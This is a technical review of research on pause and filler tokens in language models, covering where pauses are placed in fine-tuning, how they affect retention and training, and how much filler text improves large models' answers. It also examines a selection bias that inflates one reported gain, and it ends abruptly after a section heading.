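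Galashov and colleagues tested question answering and mathematics only on models that had standard pretraining, with pause tokens added during fine-tuning. Their experiment therefore supports the claim that pause pretraining improves text prediction in a model about twice the original size. They did not test whether the gains on SQuAD and CommonSenseQA hold in a larger model.

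## Why pause tokens help in fine-tuning

Adding pause tokens in fine-tuning takes much less compute than adding them in pretraining, and most later studies add them only in fine-tuning. Goyal and colleagues got mixed results this way, but other researchers have since reported gains after moving the pauses to other places in the text. These gains have the same two possible explanations as the gains from pause pretraining. The model may compute something useful at the pauses while it answers, or training with pauses may produce better parameters.

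### Testing a model with and without its pauses

Researchers can separate the two explanations by training a model with pauses and then testing it with and without them. The baseline is a model fine-tuned on the same data without pauses. If the gain over the baseline remains when the model is tested without pauses, it came from training. If the gain disappears, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have been computing at the pauses, or it may do badly because its input no longer looks like its training data.

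In *Think in Sentences*, Liu, Li and Xu (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B on general instructions with a new delimiter token after every sentence. The loss covered the delimiters, so the model also learned to write them in its answers. DROP is a reading test that requires reasoning over a passage.

| Fine-tuning | Test input | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without delimiters | Without delimiters | 72.48 | 48.50 |
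| With delimiters | Without delimiters | 71.42 | 50.90 |
| With delimiters | With delimiters | 74.91 | 54.26 |

The gain on GSM8K disappeared without delimiters in the input, as did more than half of the gain on DROP. Liu and colleagues attribute these losses to the mismatch between training and test data. The 2.4-point gain that remained on DROP suggests that training with delimiters helped even without them in the input, although the model may still have written delimiters in its own answers.

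### Placement methods

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *Learning to Insert [PAUSE] Tokens for Better Reasoning*, put pauses where the model is least confident. The model first assigns a probability to every token in each training solution. A pause then goes before each of the five least likely tokens, and the model trains on the altered solution. In "Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips", for instance, one pause goes before "48/2", where the model has to predict which calculation comes next. Galashov and colleagues point out that this method takes two passes over the data.

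On GSM8K, these pauses raised Phi-2's accuracy from 51.6% with plain fine-tuning to 56.3%, and Llama 3 8B's from 65.0% to 66.9%. Phi-3 Mini barely changed. Across three models and three datasets, the method ranked first or tied for first in six of nine cases. Placing pauses at random usually did worse than plain fine-tuning. Adding a pause after every word did worse in all nine cases, and on AQUA-RAT, a five-choice mathematics test, it cut accuracy to 17–20%, about the same as guessing.

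Liu and colleagues put delimiters at sentence ends because a sentence is a complete unit of meaning. They suspect that delimiters help the model work through written steps rather than recall facts. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, their model scored 1.1 points higher than one with plain fine-tuning when it wrote out its reasoning, but 0.7 points lower when it answered immediately.

*Pause-Tuning for Long-Context Comprehension* (Begin, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) inserts pause tokens after every paragraph of a long input. The model must find one sentence planted in up to 128,000 tokens of essays, and each attempt is scored from 1 to 10. Averaged over input lengths, scores rose by 10.6% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama and by 3.6% for an 8-billion-parameter one, compared with the original models. Each score on this task comes from three trials, and the results vary widely. The smaller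 model's score rose from 3.75 to 6.29 at 32,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1.74, but fell from 5.15 to 4.56 at 128,000.

Begin and colleagues also fine-tuned the 8B model without pauses as a control. It did much worse than the original model, scoring 5.6 at 1,000 tokens, where the original scored a perfect 10. Something probably went wrong in that training run, so the comparison cannot show that the pauses were what helped. The researchers also did not test the pause-tuned models without pauses.

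| Method | Where the pauses go | Does the loss cover them? | Present at test time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appended pauses (Goyal and colleagues) | After the question | No | Yes |
| Low-likelihood pauses (Kim and colleagues) | In the answer, before the least likely tokens | No | No |
| Sentence delimiters (Liu and colleagues) | After each sentence of question and answer | Yes | Yes |
| Pause-tuning (Begin and colleagues) | After each paragraph of a long input | Not stated | Yes |
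| Masked boundary pauses (*Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*) | In the answer, between reasoning steps or lines of code | No | No |

The two "No" entries in the last column are inferences. Neither paper describes inserting pauses into the answer at test time, and a model doesn't learn to generate pauses when they are excluded from its training loss.

### How a skipped pause changes training

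A September 2026 study introduced masked boundary pauses, which are designed purely as a change to training. "Masked" means that the loss skips the pause as a target, as in the pause pretraining of Goyal and colleagues. If a masked pause follows the first full stop in "18 purple flowers. So the total is 28.", the model is trained to predict "So" from the pause, and the full stop has no prediction target.

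This matters because a hidden state has two jobs. If $h_i$ is a hidden state at position $i$ and $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, the training signal that reaches it is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial h_i} + \sum_{j>i} \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial h_i}.$$

The left term trains the state to predict the next token, and the sum trains it to hold information that later positions can use. A masked pause after position $i$ removes the left term.

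*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that making predictions and carrying information forward interfere with each other in every transformer. Its design inserts a "predict" token after each input token, so that different positions do the two jobs. *Almost Free State Prediction Separation* (2026) gets a similar division without lengthening the sequence, by running the prediction as a parallel computation at the same position. Both designs also do extra computation when the model answers, so a gain from either one cannot be attributed to its effect on training alone.

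*Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* offers two hypotheses about what the missing signal does and reports a small pilot experiment on each. The first is mode retention, meaning that fine-tuning overwrites less of what the model already knew. The second is that the token before the pause comes to hold more information about the steps around it.

### The retention pilot

The first pilot trained a 2-layer transformer on two artificial tasks, one after the other. Each sequence has eight numbers, and each number determines the next through

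$$x_{t+1} = (a_t x_t + b_t) \bmod 37.$$

A task is a fixed list of the multipliers $a_t$ and offsets $b_t$. For example, 5 leads to 19 in a task with $a=3$ and $b=4$, but to 14 in a task with $a=10$ and $b=1$ in the same place.

The model learned the first task to over 99% accuracy. The researchers then trained copies of it on the second task for 2,000 steps, either normally or with a masked pause after every number. Both versions learned the second task almost perfectly. On the first task, the loss rose to about 6 nats without pauses and about 1.5 with them. The result held across eight random seeds.

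The pause model forgot less than the model without pauses, but it still forgot much of the earlier task. Its loss of 1.5 corresponds to giving the right number a probability of about 22%, though it once got nearly every answer right. Guessing evenly among 37 numbers gives a loss of $\ln 37 \approx 3.6$, so the model without pauses had become worse than guessing, because it was confidently applying the new rule. In a longer experiment with four tasks, the gap at the same point was smaller, with losses of 5.76 without pauses and 2.74 with them. After the fourth task, the pause model was also worse than guessing, with a loss of 6.04.

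The test also favours the pause model. Both models were tested on the first task without pauses, but the pause model was tested on the second task with them, so the pauses could act as a label for the new task. The first number of a sequence does not show which rule applies, so no model can get the next number right on both tasks when the formats are identical. The pause model can, by using the new rule when it sees pauses and the old one when it doesn't. The pilot does not test whether the pause model could do the second task without pauses, which is the ability that masked pauses need to provide in a real model.

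The researchers also prove a bound on how much fine-tuning changes a model's outputs on old inputs. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If fine-tuning moves no logit on the old inputs by more than $\delta$, the top token stays the same wherever it led by more than $2\delta$, since its logit can fall by at most $\delta$ and any other can rise by at most $\delta$. Masked pauses multiply the bound on $\delta$ by a factor $\beta$, which gives a stronger guarantee whenever $\beta$ is below 1. The proof does not establish that $\beta$ is below 1, which depends on the model and on where the pauses go. Even when it is, the stronger guarantee doesn't prove that the model forgets less.

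### What the token before the pause encodes

In the second pilot, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on 3,000 synthetic arithmetic problems in which each reasoning step ends in a whole number. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the last layer's hidden state at the full stop ending each step. One probe was trained to predict the current step's result and another to predict the next step's.

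| Model | Current step's number | Next step's number |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.182 | 0.075 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.133 | 0.062 |
| Pauses, included in the loss | 0.270 | 0.094 |
| Pauses, skipped in the loss | 0.282 | 0.104 |

Plain fine-tuning made the numbers harder for the probes to find, and pauses made them easier to find. But the probes read only the last layer, which later positions cannot attend to, so the model could not use that information in later steps. The result does show that predicting the next word displaces other information from the last layer, which is one of the hypothesis's assumptions.

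### Results on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters

The researchers then fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on about 83,000 worked mathematics problems, with an average of 16 pauses per solution. Each model's score is its average over GSM8K, the competition problems in MATH and its shorter version MATH500, the 2023 contest AMC23, and the quantitative problems in Minerva.

| Model | Plain fine-tuning, average | Masked boundary pauses, average | GSM8K change |
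|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.38 | 53.85 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.32 | 63.26 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.46 | 66.14 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.06 | 33.39 | +0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.94 | 46.20 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.70 | 51.05 | +1.4 |

The largest gain was 6.3 points, on Llama-3.2-1B, and 3.5 of those points come from seven more correct answers on AMC23, where the model solved 11 of the 40 problems instead of 4. AMC23 counts as much towards the average as GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions, even though a score near 50% on 40 problems has a standard error of about 8 points.

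The MATH scores are more convincing. The test has about 5,000 problems, and the models with masked pauses scored 0.3 to 4.7 points higher in all six cases. The paper does not report how many seeds were used for these runs, so some of the smaller gains could reflect differences between training runs. On code, the average gains were 0.4 to 2.5 points.

If the models did answer without pauses, the gains come from training, since the models had no extra positions to compute in when answering. It is less clear that the gains come from retaining what the model could already do. On Qwen3-1.7B, the researchers separated the problems that the original model had solved from those it hadn't. After fine-tuning with pauses, the model still solved 90.0% of the first group, against 89.2% after plain fine-tuning, and it solved 41.1% of the second group, against 38.2%. Based on these rates, better retention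 accounts for roughly 0.5 of the 1.7 points gained over plain fine-tuning on this measure, and newly solved problems account for the rest.

Results were similar on five general tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag, taken after mathematics training. On Qwen3-1.7B, the average was 46.0 before fine-tuning, 47.1 after plain fine-tuning and 50.3 with masked pauses. Retaining old abilities would not by itself raise the score above its starting value. The larger Qwen models and smaller Llama models did not benefit. Averages calculated from the individual scores were slightly lower with masked pauses than with plain fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B (62.1 against 62.3), Qwen3-8B (64.0 against 64.9), Llama-3.2-1B (37.0 against 38.0) and Llama-3.2-3B (49.5 against 49.8).

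The model's uncertainty at step boundaries provides more direct evidence for retention. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. On MMLU, entropy at the boundaries was 0.707 before fine-tuning, 0.403 after plain fine-tuning and 0.463 with masked pauses. The pauses preserved about a fifth of the entropy that plain fine-tuning removed. Averaged over all tokens, entropy hardly differed between the two fine-tuned models.

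### Comparing placements at an equal number of pauses

The researchers also trained the same models with the same number of pauses in other places. They report average mathematics scores for every placement only on Qwen3-1.7B, but the averages for the larger models can be calculated from their individual scores.

| Placement | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 51.38 | 61.32 | 64.46 |
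| After the question | 50.53 | 59.34 | 67.09 |
| Random places in the answer | 49.71 | 60.89 | 64.23 |
| Before low-likelihood tokens | 46.36 | 56.65 | 66.01 |
| Step boundaries, skipped in the loss | 53.85 | 63.26 | 66.14 |
| Step boundaries, included in the loss | 51.29 | 59.43 | Not reported |

At 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, masked boundary pauses were the only version that beat plain fine-tuning. At 8 billion, pauses after the question beat them, and pauses before low-likelihood tokens did about as well. Boundary placement is therefore a good choice for the smaller models, but one of several options at 8 billion.

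Including the pauses in the loss removed the whole gain at 1.7 billion parameters. In the probing pilot, the same change made almost no difference to what the full stop encoded. The models and tasks differ, but this suggests that the improvement in answers does not come from the extra information in the last layer. Liu and colleagues improved performance with delimiters included in the loss, but their model also had the delimiters at test time.

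Kim and colleagues' explanation for their low-likelihood pauses is almost the opposite of the retention account. They argue that an unfamiliar token in front of a hard word makes that word even harder to predict, which raises its loss and strengthens its training signal. They compare this with focal loss, which multiplies the usual penalty $-\log p$ by $(1-p)^\gamma$ so that training concentrates on difficult examples. With $\gamma=2$, a token predicted with probability 0.9 keeps 1% of its penalty, and one predicted with probability 0.1 keeps 81%. They infer from the higher training loss that pauses shift the parameters more than plain fine-tuning does. On the retention account, a good pause should reduce the damage from such shifts. Low-likelihood pauses scored poorly on the two smaller Qwen models, which is evidence against the method as a general recipe but doesn't settle which account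 is right.

### Pauses in reinforcement learning

The clearest case of a training effect comes from reinforcement learning, because there the pauses never appear while the model writes. The researchers used GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each problem, here eight, and compares them with one another. Each answer $i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the right answers have an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

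The model sampled answers without pauses and received rewards for them. The researchers inserted pauses into these answers only when calculating the parameter update. Early in training, the model trained with pauses produced more groups that mixed right and wrong answers, and its reward rose faster. The researchers attribute this to retention, since a model that keeps more of its original variety should produce more varied answers.

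Average accuracy over four mathematics tests rose only slightly, by 1.3 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 0.4 on Qwen3-4B. On Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose by 7.5 points on AMC23, or three problems, but fell from 30.2 to 23.9 on Minerva and by 0.6 points on GSM8K. The faster rise in reward occurred on both models and is better evidence that pause tokens help than the final scores are.

### Gains from appended pauses

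Retention of earlier knowledge is a poor explanation for gains from pauses placed after the question. The model predicts the answer's first token from the last pause, but it predicts every later token from an ordinary position, as in plain fine-tuning. Training can therefore overwrite what the model knew nearly as easily. Yet pauses in this position raised the mathematics average of Qwen3-8B by 2.6 points.

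Liu and colleagues also found gains from ten appended pauses on Llama 3 8B, larger than those from their own sentence delimiters on GSM8K (75.4 against 74.9) and DROP (56.0 against 54.3). But general knowledge scores fell, from 59.0 to 56.1 on MMLU and from 26.9 to 24.2 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This is the reverse of the pattern we would expect if pauses worked by protecting old knowledge.

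These gains are more consistent with extra computation. On DROP, the model answers without writing out its reasoning, so the pauses are the only positions between the question and the answer, and they can attend to the whole passage. SQuAD, where Goyal and colleagues found a gain after pause pretraining, is the same kind of task. Liu and colleagues did not report testing the appended-pause model with its pauses removed, so part of their gain could still come from training.

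Retention also cannot explain results from models trained from scratch, which have nothing to retain. For example, the small causal transformers that London and Kanade trained on parity needed pauses to learn the longer strings.

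## Filler tokens in large models that were never trained on them

Training with pause tokens gives a model practice in using the extra positions. Most users of a large language model cannot retrain it and can only add filler, such as dots or numbers, to its context. Researchers who tried this in 2023 found almost no gain. By 2026, a similar experiment had raised the accuracy of some models by 10 to 30 points.

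### The null results of 2023

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a written chain of thought improves a model's answers simply because the extra tokens give the model more computation, while the words hardly matter. The tests used a 175-billion-parameter chat model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, which covered school science, algebra word problems, logic, exam subjects, common misconceptions and plausible continuations of a text.

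The researchers sampled 100 chains of thought for each question. They then replaced the chain of thought with a row of filler tokens, each a space followed by three full stops. The rows ranged from zero tokens to the length of the longest chain for that question, in steps of five tokens.

Filler tokens did not raise accuracy on any of the eight question sets. Accuracy fell slightly as the filler got longer on TruthfulQA (misconceptions) and OpenBookQA (school science), perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training.

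Most of these question sets left little room for filler tokens to help, however. A written chain of thought added only 0.8 to 4.4 points on six of them and lowered the HellaSwag score by 4.7 points. The exception was AQuA, the algebra set, where it raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. The null result for filler tokens is therefore most informative on AQuA.

In informal experiments the same year, a researcher had the models write the filler themselves, for example by counting or reciting the alphabet. Each prompt included three worked examples. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not improve and often made mistakes in the filler, such as skipping a number. The GPT-3 models also did not improve on harder reasoning tasks, even when the researcher measured the probability of the right answer, which can reveal smaller effects than accuracy.

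GPT-4 was the exception, with accuracy on GSM8K rising by about 10 points. This gain was unexpected because most GSM8K problems are serial, but it held up with a second version of the prompt. GPT-4 did not improve on quadratic sequences, and its results for addition and greatest common divisors were too noisy to show a clear trend.

### Gains in recent models

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported in 2025 and 2026 that several recent models benefit from filler, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. One of his tests used three-step questions in which each step depends on the result of the previous one. Brauer and colleagues report that 300 filler tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on these questions from 18% to 34%. According to Baherwani and colleagues, Greenblatt also found gains from repeating the question.

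Gemini and Claude are closed models, so outsiders can study their answers but not their hidden states. Brauer and colleagues therefore looked for the same effect in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.

Their prompt begins with an instruction to answer immediately, without any reasoning, and a notice that a certain number of filler tokens will follow the question. The same five examples come next for every question. Each contains a question, a row of filler, the label "Answer:" and the correct answer. The real question follows in the same format. The examples show where the filler goes but contain no intermediate steps, so the prompt does not provide dense supervision.

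The table gives accuracy without and with filler. The intermediate results are facts the model has to recall in the first three tasks, and numbers it has to calculate in the last.

| Task | What the model has to do | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | Recall a number and add a given number to it | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Two-fact addition | Recall two atomic numbers and add them | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
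| Letter position | Recall a city or an element and pick out one letter of its name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | Find a variable's value through another variable, then calculate with it | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

For the one-fact task, Brauer and colleagues kept only facts that DeepSeek V3 could state correctly at least three times out of four when asked directly. When the model got a question wrong, it could therefore usually state the fact on its own, but failed to retrieve it and add to it in a single pass.

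The equation problems require four calculations in a fixed order. They also define irrelevant variables, so the model cannot simply use the most recent numbers. Kimi K2 was much worse at this task, so the researchers gave it an easier version, and the two models' scores are not comparable. Every filler length produced a statistically significant gain on the equations.

DeepSeek V3's three-point gain on two-fact addition is probably real, but it is the least certain of these results. With a count as filler, 135 of the 1,500 answers changed from wrong to right. Brauer and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.0005 from McNemar's test, which compares the number of changes in each direction. That p-value implies that roughly 85 answers changed from right to wrong, for a net gain of about 50 answers, or just over 3 points.

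Another large open model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on letter position, from 43% to 47%, but not on addition, so size alone does not guarantee a gain.

### Models trained to reason, and filler they write themselves

DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 were not trained with reinforcement learning on written chains of thought, as "reasoning models" are, but K2's successor, Kimi K2.5, was. Brauer and colleagues prefilled an empty reasoning section so that K2.5 would answer without visible reasoning. Filler raised its accuracy from 39% to 48% on two-fact addition and from 31% to 46% on the equations, similar to the gains in Kimi K2. Reasoning training therefore isn't necessary for a model to benefit from filler, and in this case it did not remove the benefit.

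Kimi K2.5 also benefited from filler it wrote itself. On the equations, it scored 28.7% without filler, 39.2% after writing 25 dots and 45.8% after counting to 25. These scores exclude some attempts, mostly ones where the model skipped the filler (21% of all attempts) or wrote the wrong amount (7%).

Baherwani and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with the word "pause" repeated as filler, either prefilled or generated by the model. On four-digit multiplication, the model scored 71.8% without filler, 80.7% with prefilled filler and 82.0% with generated filler. On multi-step arithmetic, the corresponding scores were 45.8%, 52.5% and 53.5%. The two kinds of filler differ by about a point, which could be chance. Telling the model about the filler in the instructions made no difference to the gain.

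### How much filler, where, and of what kind

On one-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 reached about 72% with 100 filler items and stayed there up to 500. Across the tasks, Brauer and colleagues found that gains grew with filler length, levelled off, and then shrank at very long lengths. Hundreds of extra positions probably help little on a two-step question, and the additional tokens also compete for the model's attention.

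Baherwani and colleagues confirmed on Opus 4.5 that filler has to follow the question to help. Filler after the question raised accuracy by 8.9 points on multiplication and 6.7 on arithmetic. The same filler before the question raised multiplication accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered arithmetic accuracy by 1.6.

The two papers differ on how much the kind of filler matters. In Brauer and colleagues' one-fact test, dots, counting and the alphabet gave similar gains, while scrambled versions of the count and the alphabet levelled off about 10 points lower. The researchers conclude that the content of the tokens matters little as long as the sequence isn't disruptive.

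Baherwani and colleagues tested 17 kinds of filler and found that the best kind depended on the model, the task and the number of worked examples. Nearly all of them helped Opus 4.5 and none hurt its performance, but some helped on only one task. Random tokens, for example, improved its arithmetic but not its multiplication.

Results for Qwen3-235B were less consistent. All 17 kinds of filler helped it count the variables in a piece of code, and none helped with arithmetic. On multiplication, the effect depended on the number of worked examples in the prompt. With no examples, 100 filler tokens raised the score by an average of 0.9 points, but the standard deviation across the 17 kinds was 5.2 points, and five kinds lowered the score. With two examples, the average gain was 1.6 points and 16 kinds helped. Random numbers and the digits of pi lowered the score without examples but were among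 the most helpful kinds with ten.

With ten examples, the scores for the different kinds of filler had a standard deviation of only 1.2 points. A score near 70% on 1,000 problems has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so much of the ranking with ten examples could be noise. The differences without examples are too large for noise to explain.

Filler can also change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to extra computation. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication with ten examples when the researchers ran it themselves. Adding lists of animals, fruits or colours as filler cut this to almost zero, because the model stopped using the short answer format and produced very long outputs. The most helpful filler, the Fibonacci numbers, added 1.5 points.

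These results make the null findings of 2023 harder to interpret. The prompt that Lanham and colleagues print has no worked examples containing filler, so the format may have limited their model's performance. The informal experiments included such examples, but GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 still did not improve. Neither 2026 paper reran the older question sets, so part of the apparent change since 2023 could be due to the different tasks. Baherwani and colleagues chose tasks with short questions so that filler would make up a large share of the total computation.

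### Thirteen models compared

Baherwani and colleagues then gave 13 models the same filler, a count from 1 to 100, which takes about 200 tokens. Every prompt had ten worked examples. The arithmetic problems nest five to seven operations in brackets. A shorter problem in the same format is ((1 + 3) − (15 % 7)) × 2, where % gives the remainder after division. The multiplication problems use two four-digit numbers, because most models can multiply three-digit numbers without reasoning and none can reliably multiply five-digit ones.

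| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Change with filler | Multiplication, no filler | Change with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 | +30.0 | 65.7 | +7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | +11.2 | 71.8 | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | +10.7 | 96.0 | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | +8.7 | 61.0 | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 | +3.0 | 33.2 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 | +0.1 | 98.5 | +1.5 |
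| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | −1.8 | 70.6 | +7.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | −0.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | −2.9 | 99.3 | −0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | +0.6 | 77.0 | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 | +0.2 | 31.5 | +4.3 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | +1.5 | 42.2 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | −1.3 | 69.6 | −0.4 |

The asterisks mark models whose providers do not allow prefilling. For scores in the middle of the range, a change of less than about 4 points could easily be due to chance.

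Opus 4.5 has the clearest gains, more than 10 points on arithmetic and 10 on multiplication. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B show no convincing gain on either task, though each had plenty of room to improve on at least one. Qwen3.5-397B also gained nothing, but it already scored 99.3% on multiplication. Qwen3-235B did gain on multiplication with other kinds of filler, so a zero in this table applies only to counting filler.

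Filler did not improve arithmetic scores for any of the seven open-weight models. Low starting scores could explain this for some of them, since filler cannot help a model that can't do the operations at all. They are less likely to explain the result for DeepSeek V3.2, which started at 34.5% and gained nothing, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 31.5% and gained 8.7 points.

Whether filler helps depends on the task as well as the model. Kimi K2.5 gained 15 points on Brauer and colleagues' equations but nothing on this arithmetic. The equations use only addition, subtraction and multiplication by 2 or 3, while the arithmetic problems include products of two-digit numbers and integer division. Perhaps filler helps a model organise several easy steps but does little for a step it cannot do reliably. Neither paper tested this.

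### Why Opus 4.6's 30 points are suspect

The largest number in the table, for Opus 4.6, is probably inflated. Prefilling "Answer:" keeps a model from reasoning visibly, but the provider of Opus 4.6 does not allow prefilling. The researchers could only ask the model not to reason and discard any output in which it reasoned anyway.

Models told to use filler instead of reasoning are more likely to reason visibly anyway on hard problems, so excluding those responses leaves problems that are easier than average. Suppose a model gets 90% of 500 easy problems right and 30% of 500 hard ones, or 60% overall. If it reasons visibly on 80% of the easy problems and 98% of the hard ones, only 100 easy problems and 10 hard ones remain. Its accuracy on those is about 85%, an apparent gain of 25 points even if filler has no effect.

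Opus 4.6 reasoned visibly in about 90% of its arithmetic outputs when asked to write counting filler. The error margins in the paper confirm how few answers were left. Baherwani and colleagues describe these as 95% intervals, but for most models they match one standard error on 1,000 problems, which is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \frac{p(1-p)}{s^2},$$

where $p$ is the accuracy and $N$ the number of answers counted. Opus 4.6 scored 91.7% with filler, with a margin of 3.1 points, which gives an $N$ of about 80. Without filler it scored 61.7%, with a margin of 2.4, which gives about 410. The two scores therefore come from different and unequal selections of the same 1,000 problems.

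The researchers tested Opus 4.5 with and without "Answer:" prefilled, which gives some idea of how large the distortion can be. When the model wrote its own counting filler, it reasoned visibly in 61% of outputs and scored 67.4% on the rest. With the prefill, visible reasoning almost disappeared and accuracy fell to between 57% and 58%. Selection had thus added about 10 points and nearly doubled the apparent uplift. Opus 4.6 disobeyed instructions more often, so its bias could be larger. The researchers' summary leaves this result out and gives 13 points as the largest gain from filler.

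Opus 4.6's gain of 7.1 points on multiplication is more credible, because its error margins are consistent with nearly all 1,000 answers being present. GPT-5.2's arithmetic score with filler has the same problem as Opus 4.6's, with only about 540 answers counted. GPT-5.5's scores need caution for another reason: it scored 99.8% on arithmetic without filler, more than four times GPT-5.2's score, and the researchers could not use prefilling to force it to answer immediately.

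### Were the models taught to use filler by accident?

Pfau and colleagues concluded in 2024 that models need dense supervision to use filler, and that ordinary text was unlikely to provide it. Results on large models contradict the second claim. DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and several closed models gain from filler, and none is known to have been trained for it, though developers rarely publish their training data, even when they publish a model's weights. Baherwani and colleagues point out that developers have a commercial reason to train for this ability, since a model that does more of its work on prefilled tokens is cheaper to run.

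If nobody trained the models to use filler on purpose, they may still have learned it in one of two ways.

One way large models may have learned to use filler tokens is from written solutions. The web contains enormous numbers of worked calculations, which provide targets for intermediate steps. A large model could use the filler positions to do arithmetic it learned from textbooks and code, as Pfau and colleagues' 3SUM models did with their pair sums. Pfau and colleagues had allowed for this possibility if ordinary text contained enough parallel solutions. Under this explanation, models still need dense supervision, but they get it from ordinary text.

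Alternatively, models may learn to use filler tokens by predicting ordinary text, which is full of tokens that carry little information, such as punctuation, line breaks and repeated formatting. A model could learn to use these positions for computation that helps it predict later words, as Goyal and colleagues' model did with pause tokens. A row of dots would then be a longer run of such positions. But their standard model, trained on ordinary web text, gained nothing from full stops, so this explanation has to assume that the ability appears only in larger or better-trained models.

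Both accounts fit the available results, and both could be true. Distinguishing them would require training large models on text with and without worked solutions and testing each with filler. The worked examples in the prompt cannot be the main source of the ability, because they contain no intermediate steps and the model's parameters do not change. They may show a model when to use an ability it already has.

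### Gains on serial tasks

The large models do not fit the other part of the 2024 conclusion, that only parallelizable tasks benefit. Of Brauer and colleagues' four tasks, only two-fact addition has two look-ups that the model can do at the same time, and DeepSeek V3 gained least on it. Both models gained most on the system of equations, which has four calculations in a fixed order. Gemini 3 Pro's three-step questions are also serial.

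However, these chains are short, and DeepSeek V3's roughly 60 layers are plenty for four small calculations in a single pass, so the theory doesn't rule out a gain. Even on a serial task, the model may have parallel work at each step, such as searching the definitions for the right variable or making several attempts at the same sum. Only positions after the question can use information about which variable it asks for, and an immediate answer leaves very few of them, so filler adds more.

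Baherwani and colleagues tested models on multiplication, which is parallelizable, and nested arithmetic, which is partly serial because inner brackets must be evaluated first. Opus 4.5 gained about the same on both.

The theory predicts that filler will stop helping once a chain needs more consecutive steps than the model's layers can carry out. Neither paper tested this, since their longest problems have seven operations. A test would lengthen the chain one step at a time to find where the gain from filler disappears while a written chain of thought still works. Until someone does this, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the 2024 one, that extra positions can help with short serial problems as well as parallel ones. Some of the gain may also come from something other than work on the question, because in one of Baherwani and colleagues' tests the gain remained when the filler could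 not attend to the question.

The newest models in these comparisons are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the results do not cover models released after mid-2026. Repeating the experiment on later models will be harder because GPT-5.5 already scores above 98% on both tasks, so filler can barely improve its results, and because researchers cannot prefill the answers of GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.6 to prevent visible reasoning.

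## What causes the gain in large models

Adding a row of dots to a prompt gives the model more positions in which to work on the question, but it also changes how the prompt looks, puts the answer further from the question and takes up some of the model's attention. Any of these changes could raise accuracy, and the scores alone don't show which one did.

### Four explanations

The most direct explanation is that the model recalls a fact or does part of a calculation at the filler positions, then uses the result at the answer position.

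The filler could instead act as a cue. Models learn in pretraining which kinds of text tend to follow others, so a neat count before "Answer:" might make a short, exact number more likely. In that case the filler changes how the model answers without helping it compute the answer.

Filler also shifts positions and attention, whether or not the model uses it. The attention weights at each position add up to 1, so any weight on the dots leaves less for the rest of the prompt.

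Finally, filler might make a model's guesses more varied without making any single guess more likely to be right. Suppose a model always solves the same half of a set of problems and always fails the other half. It scores 50% with one attempt per problem, and still scores 50% with eight attempts when one correct attempt is enough. A model with a 50% chance of solving every problem on each independent attempt also scores 50% on average with one attempt, but 99.6% with eight.

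| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Computation on the question | The gain disappears if the filler cannot attend to the question. Filler states copied from another question pull the answer towards that question's answer. |
| Cue | The gain remains if the filler cannot attend to the question. It depends on the kind of filler and on the examples in the prompt. |
| Shifted positions and attention | The gain remains if the filler cannot attend to the question. Researchers can reproduce it by changing the model's internal values directly. |
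| More varied guesses | The best of several answers improves, but a single answer does not. |

In reinforcement learning runs by Baherwani and colleagues, filler that the model wrote itself added about one percentage point to the share of multiplication problems solved in at least one of eight attempts. They suggested that the filler might have made the model's guesses more varied. That cannot explain the gains in Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek V3, which were measured on single answers.

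### Attention moves to the filler

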